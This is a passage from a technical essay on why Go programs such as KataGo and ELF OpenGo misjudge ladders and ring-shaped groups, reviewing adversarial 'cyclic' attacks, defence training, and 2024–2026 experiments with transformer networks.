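The table includes results from all these experiments. The result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 rollouts comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary.

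| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's rollouts | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Further retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | New cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
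| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same | 4,096 | 4% |

Every defended network still lost many games to some attacker, but the defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won most games at 512 rollouts and almost none at 4,096, whereas the original cyclic attacker had won 97.3% at 4,096. The win rates against different networks don't measure whether KataGo improved, because the attackers also changed and had different amounts of training.

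The nine rounds also provide evidence about forgetting. Each improved network continued to beat the attackers from earlier rounds, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to a replay buffer large enough to hold training games from every round. This result supports the idea that a larger buffer could have steadied ELF OpenGo, though Tseng and colleagues did not try a smaller one. However, the attackers could still beat earlier networks even though their own buffers lost all the games from one round during the next, so a skill can survive after the games that taught it have left the buffer.

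Training against a known attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much, so the training covered only a few kinds of ring. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists some of the ways rings differ, including size, eyes, liberties and the state of the group inside. A human would see these as variations on one idea, but a network that learns to handle one kind may still misjudge another.

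In the "gift" attack, which involves no ring, KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one in return, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. Wu found that changing this rule does not change the network's predictions in these positions, although the network receives the rule as an input. His best guess is that the network learned to treat similar shapes as harmless because the rule almost never matters in them. Because the mistake is only two or three moves deep, extra search corrects it more easily than the cyclic mistake.

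### KataGo in 2026

Volunteers have continued to train KataGo. KataGo's training site added two strong new networks in March and April 2026 and rates the second, a 40-block network, as the strongest. These ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which can't reveal a weakness that all of them share. The site gives no results against cyclic attackers, so the 56% loss rate of the May 2024 network is a better guide to the remaining risk than any newer rating. That rate may not apply to the new networks, which differ in size and training.

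KataGo also lost a handicap match in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who had lost all five of his games to ELF OpenGo in 2018, beat it by two games to one. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong report on the deciding game, Shin received two stones, which gave him an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning at the start. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours. The deciding game was a contest for territory with no fierce fighting in the middle, so it does not look like a cyclic attack. Shin needed two extra stones to win an ordinary game, whereas Pelrine had beaten a KataGo-based program after giving it nine.

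### Do ladders and rings have a common cause?

In both cases, a program that beats professionals misjudges a long chain of stones that a beginner could judge correctly, and more search reduces the errors without eliminating them. However, a ring stays in place while the attacker surrounds it and is often captured within ten moves of its last chance to escape, whereas a ladder can run for 57 moves.

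Wu's explanation for the cyclic errors is that the network can count the same liberties more than once when a chain forms a ring. To judge a long chain, a convolutional network has to add up liberties by passing information from stone to stone. For example, if a stone has one liberty of its own and a count of three arrives from the east, the network passes a count of four to the west. Each count stops when it reaches the end of a chain, but a ring has no end, so the count can come back to where it started and be added again. A ring with six liberties might then look as safe as a chain with twelve.

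Wu supports this explanation with edited positions. The misjudgement disappears when he breaks the ring, even if the group inside is still surrounded, and it does not depend on whether the liberties lie inside or outside. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast by changing the colour of a single stone. These edits are good evidence that the closed ring matters, but they do not show that the network counts liberties twice. Wu put his confidence in the general explanation at over 70% and agreed in the forum thread that he had not proved it.

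Double counting would not produce ladder errors, because a program can misjudge a ladder without any closed loop. It also always makes a ring look too safe, while ladder errors varied in direction, with ELF OpenGo tending to treat ladders as broken and Leela Zero tending to treat them as working. KataGo's ladder inputs greatly reduced its ladder mistakes but did not protect its rings. This is weaker evidence of separate causes than it seems, because the inputs reduce ladder mistakes without removing any underlying difficulty.

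The two weaknesses more plausibly share a cause in training. Both persist because a program rarely loses self-play games through them. Wu estimates that large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, and two copies of a program that misjudges them are unlikely to create or attack one. Ladders influence far more games, but players seldom play long ones out. In both cases the network also appears to learn piecemeal. Du found separate mechanisms for ladders running in different directions, and Tseng and colleagues found that training against one kind of ring did not protect against others.

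If rare training examples are the common factor, networks should also make mistakes in rare positions that involve neither long chains nor long sequences. The gift attack is one such case. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* describes another, in which a small network trained to decide whether a local group can live misjudged rare patterns. But rarity is a very broad explanation. It implies that networks will have blind spots but not which ones, and it doesn't explain why AlphaGo Zero took so long to learn ladders, which are much more familiar than large rings.

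ELF OpenGo is better suited than KataGo to testing whether errors on ladders and cyclic positions have a common cause, because its network has to judge ladders without special inputs. Researchers could run both kinds of position through the same public checkpoints. If the two kinds of error rose and fell together while the network's overall strength stayed level, a common cause would become more likely. If ladder play improved but errors on cyclic positions stayed the same, that would suggest separate causes.

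An opponent who knows the cyclic attack can set out to build a ring from the first moves of a game, whereas ELF OpenGo lost stones to ladder mistakes when a ladder happened to arise. Ju and colleagues could use the cyclic attacker to generate ring positions, but they knew of no established strategy for inducing ladders, so they collected 1,655,000 training examples from games on the Tygem server.

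## 2024 to 2026: testing whether network design is the cause

Facebook AI Research blamed ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes partly on its convolutional design, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. If that is right, a network with a different design should judge ladders better after learning from the same games. Researchers can test this with transformers, the design behind today's language models, which can connect any two points on the board in a single step. Ju and colleagues added transformer blocks to a Go network and measured how well it judged ladders and rings. Tseng and colleagues replaced all the convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, trained the new network by self-play and then attacked it.

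### What a transformer block changes

A transformer block works on a list of numbers for each of the 361 points. From each list it computes three others: a query q, a key k and a content u. (Programmers call u the "value", but it has nothing to do with the network's estimate of who will win.) A score then sets how much point i draws on point j:

s_ij = q_i · (k_j + r_ij) / √d

Here d is the length of the query, and r_ij is a learned list of numbers that depends on where j lies relative to i. The block turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

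w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_im), summed over all points m,

and updates point i with the weighted sum Σ w_ij · u_j over all points j. This operation is called attention. Each block in Ju and colleagues' network does it four times in parallel, with different learned weights.

In the first section's ladder, attention can therefore carry information from the white stone at Q15 to E4 within one block, whereas a convolutional network needs at least 11 layers. Unlike KataGo's global pooling, attention also preserves the stone's exact location, which determines whether the stone breaks the ladder.

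The network still has to learn which relative positions matter and what happens when the staircase runs into several stones. It may even learn about near and distant ladder breakers separately, since r_ij differs for each distance, and distant ones would again be rare in training. Transformers are thus a better test of whether distance is the obstacle than of whether networks memorize ladders one length at a time. A recurrent network would test memorization better because it applies the same layers repeatedly, so it could learn one diagonal step of a ladder and reuse it. No ladder test of a recurrent Go network appears to have been published.

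### Two networks, one set of human games

Ju and colleagues first looked for a good arrangement of convolutional and transformer blocks, using a 9-by-9 board. They trained 11 networks of six blocks each by self-play, then tested each one against four KataGo networks, giving it two seconds per move. The purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games and the pure transformer won 39.9%. The best arrangement, with a transformer block in every third position, won 60.8%.

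The pure transformer may have done poorly largely because it was slow. It took 8.1 milliseconds to evaluate a position, compared with 3.1 for the convolutional network, so it could search less than half as much in the same time. The best mixed network was also slower than the convolutional network, at 4.6 milliseconds, but it won more games. It had fewer parameters (6.0 million, compared with 7.1 million), so its advantage did not come from being larger.

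For the full-size board, the team compared two ten-block networks. One had only residual blocks, and the other had transformer blocks in the fourth, seventh and tenth positions. To save computation, both learned from a million games between players ranked 7 to 9 dan on the Tygem server instead of from self-play.

| Measure | Convolutional network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against four small KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
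| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |
| Mean squared error on rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the cyclic attacker | 70.44% | 23.91% |

The difference in games won corresponds to about 50 Elo points, so the two networks are much closer in overall strength than in how they handle ladders and rings.

### How to read the ladder scores

To measure what the networks had learned about ladders, Ju and colleagues froze both and added a new output, the ladder head, to each. They trained only this head, on about 1.66 million ladders from Tygem games, to output 1 if the chased stones can escape and −1 if they cannot. They tested it on another 166,500 ladders. This probe tests for information about how a chase ends, while Tomlin and colleagues' probe of ELF OpenGo tested only for information about whether one can begin.

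The convolutional network's score of 59% shows that it contains information about how ladders end. An answer counted as correct only if it was above 0.5 for an escape or below −0.5 for a capture. The sets contained equal numbers of escapes and captures, so a head that had learned nothing would do best to answer about 0 every time and would score 0%, not the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The same rule makes the size of the gap uncertain. If an answer of 0.5 means a 75% chance of escape, a correct answer given with 70% confidence counts as a failure, just as a wrong answer given with certainty does. If all the failures were answers too uncertain to pass, and half of them leaned the right way, scoring by direction alone would give the convolutional network about 80% and the mixed one 90%, which halves the gap. Ju and colleagues do not report how many answers fell in the middle band.

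With 166,500 test ladders, the margin of error is about a quarter of a point, so chance in the choice of ladders cannot explain a 21-point gap. That margin does not cover differences between training runs, and the team trained only one network of each kind. Still, the gap is large and both networks learned from the same games, which makes this the best evidence so far that design affects what a Go network learns about ladders.

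It's less clear how far the result applies to ELF OpenGo. The convolutional network has about 21 layers, which is barely enough for a signal to cross the board once and gives only one and a half layers for each diagonal step of the longest ladder. ELF OpenGo's final model has 41 layers. In xela's tests, a 40-block Leela Zero network with no transformer blocks could tell a working ladder from a broken one, so greater depth or longer training may bring some of the same benefit. Results broken down by ladder length would help show whether distance is the problem. If it is, the two networks should do about equally well on short ladders and differ more on long ones.

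The scores also don't measure how often either network would misplay a ladder in a game. The heads evaluated each position without search, whereas ELF OpenGo used at least 1,600 rollouts in its ladder test. Search could correct many of the errors, or it could fail to explore the ladder at all.

Like any probe, the ladder head may also find information that the network does not use to choose moves. Wu's network with a diagonal block did not learn ladders from human games, yet the ladder head got the right answer from Ju and colleagues' mixed network four times out of five. Attention may explain this difference, or it may be easier for a network to carry information about distant stones to the right place than to learn to act on it. Checking the mixed network's own move probabilities on the same ladders would help decide between these explanations.

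Ju and colleagues also show an attention map, which pictures the weights w_ij for one point. It highlights three chased stones and the distant stone they can reach. The map is suggestive, but the network has three transformer blocks with four sets of weights in each, so there were 12 such maps to choose from for every point on the board. Even with attention, the mixed network failed on one ladder in five.

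### Rings already on the board

For rings, the team gave each network another output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. They tested this output on late positions from 24 games in which the cyclic attacker had trapped KataGo. A prediction that is certain and wrong has a squared error of 4, and a prediction of 0, which favours neither side, has a squared error of 1.

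In 11 of the 24 games, the convolutional network's error was above 3.6, meaning it predicted with near certainty that doomed stones would survive. The mixed network's error was never that high, but its average of 1.07 was no better than answering 0 for every stone. Its predictions were almost perfect for some rings and worse than answering 0 in 11 games. Attention removed most of the extreme errors, but the network still did not evaluate rings reliably.

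Each network then played the attacker 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The mixed network lost less often from every opening, but its losses ranged from none of the 30 games to half of them, depending on the opening. This is encouraging, but the attacker had learned to beat KataGo. The result doesn't show how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it, and KataGo's earlier defences had failed against attackers trained to beat them.

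### A transformer trained by self-play

Tseng and colleagues trained such an attacker using a 16-layer vision transformer, a network design from image recognition. They trained it much as Wu trains KataGo, but only on games that transformers had played, so it could not learn a misjudgement from a convolutional network's moves. Training took 563 GPU-days, or about a year and a half on one GPU.

The program was weaker than a convolutional one with the same amount of search, but the team estimates that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 rollouts per move. They based this estimate on games against KataGo and against the public on the KGS server. The program also won two of three games against professionals.

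The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 rollouts per move. After the team trained it further against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 rollouts, twice the number at which the transformer matched top humans. The new attacker tended to build small groups inside the ring and to fill most of the board. A human expert on the team could also carry out the attack.

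Limited reach cannot explain these losses, because attention connects every part of the ring directly. The transformer misevaluated rings even on an 11-by-11 board, where the longest distance is only ten points. A network can access the whole board and still evaluate a chain by rules that work for ordinary groups, because those rules rarely fail in its training games.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the cyclic weakness, although they allow that a much deeper transformer might not have it. Their experiment shows that a network without convolution can have the weakness. Testing whether convolution makes it worse would require a convolutional network of similar strength and an attacker with as much training. Ju and colleagues compared two similar networks and found that the design made a large difference. The two results are compatible if attention reduces the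 number of rings that a network misjudges and a determined attacker finds the ones that remain.

### If not convolution, then self-play?

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits is under little pressure to explore, and it may settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. Ju and colleagues instead expected self-play to make their mixed network more resistant than training on human games had.

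Their convolutional network is evidence against the self-play explanation, because it never played a training game against itself, yet it misjudged most of the rings and lost 70% of its games to the attacker. So the weakness can arise without self-play, and it can also arise without convolution. All of these networks trained on games in which rings in danger are rare, whether people or programs played them.

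In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu also cites the rarity of training examples as part of the explanation. An eye is false if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it. Roughly, this is the case when the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to the eye. The rule fails for the two-headed dragon, a group that loops back on itself and lives with two eyes that the rule counts as false. People also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand it once someone explains it. Wu thinks a network extrapolates from ordinary groups until it has seen enough of the exceptions.

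Results from KataGo support this. According to Go Magic, adding examples by hand has corrected the vast majority of the ring positions that KataGo used to misjudge, and that work began while its networks were still convolutional. Wu still considers the problem unsolved because rings vary too much for anyone to supply examples of them all.

The transformer also had trouble with a different kind of position in one of its games against professionals. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how Ryan Li opened the game with the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner sequence that earlier programs also handled badly. The transformer made several mistakes in it. KataGo had learned to play the sequence from positions that people constructed for the purpose, and the transformer's training did not include them. This is only one game, but here too a familiar weakness seems to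 have returned in a new design when the extra examples were missing.

With ladders, unlike rings, changes to network design and to training data have each helped separately. Wu improved ladder play by training convolutional networks directly on ladders, and Ju and colleagues improved it by changing the design while keeping the same games. A better design may therefore let a network learn from a weaker signal. Nobody has yet measured ladder play in a transformer trained by self-play without ladder inputs, which is the combination closest to ELF OpenGo.

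### KataGo's move to transformers

Until 2026, KataGo's public training run improved mainly by using larger or more efficient convolutional networks. It moved from 40 blocks to 60 in January 2022, then to a design with 18 nested blocks in 2023 and 28 in 2024. On 29 July 2026, the KataGo project released the first version of its software that supports transformers, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. Self-play began switching to them in late August. By November, a transformer had replaced the 40-block network from April at the top of the project's ratings, although the developers suspected that training problems were still limiting the new networks.

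Chess programs have made a similar change. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) reports that a transformer added more than 100 Elo points to the open-source program Leela Chess Zero.

These gains are in ordinary playing strength, and KataGo's site lists no ladder or cyclic-attack results for the new networks. But the change makes a better experiment possible. The project added the first transformers before self-play switched to them, so they must have learned from games that earlier networks generated. Researchers could take one of these transformers and a convolutional network trained on many of the same games, then train a new cyclic attacker against each with equal computation. A ladder comparison would be less informative if both networks received KataGo's ladder inputs.

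### The ladder test that nobody has repeated

Nobody appears to have repeated ELF OpenGo's checkpoint-by-checkpoint ladder test, either on Facebook's public networks or during another program's training. Ju and colleagues tested ladder play only once, after training, and Tseng and colleagues did not test it. It is therefore unknown whether a transformer's ladder play would also get worse after each cut in the learning rate.

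Network design could explain why ELF OpenGo still made ladder mistakes at the end of training. It can't by itself explain why the program got worse at ladders and then recovered, because the design stayed the same throughout.
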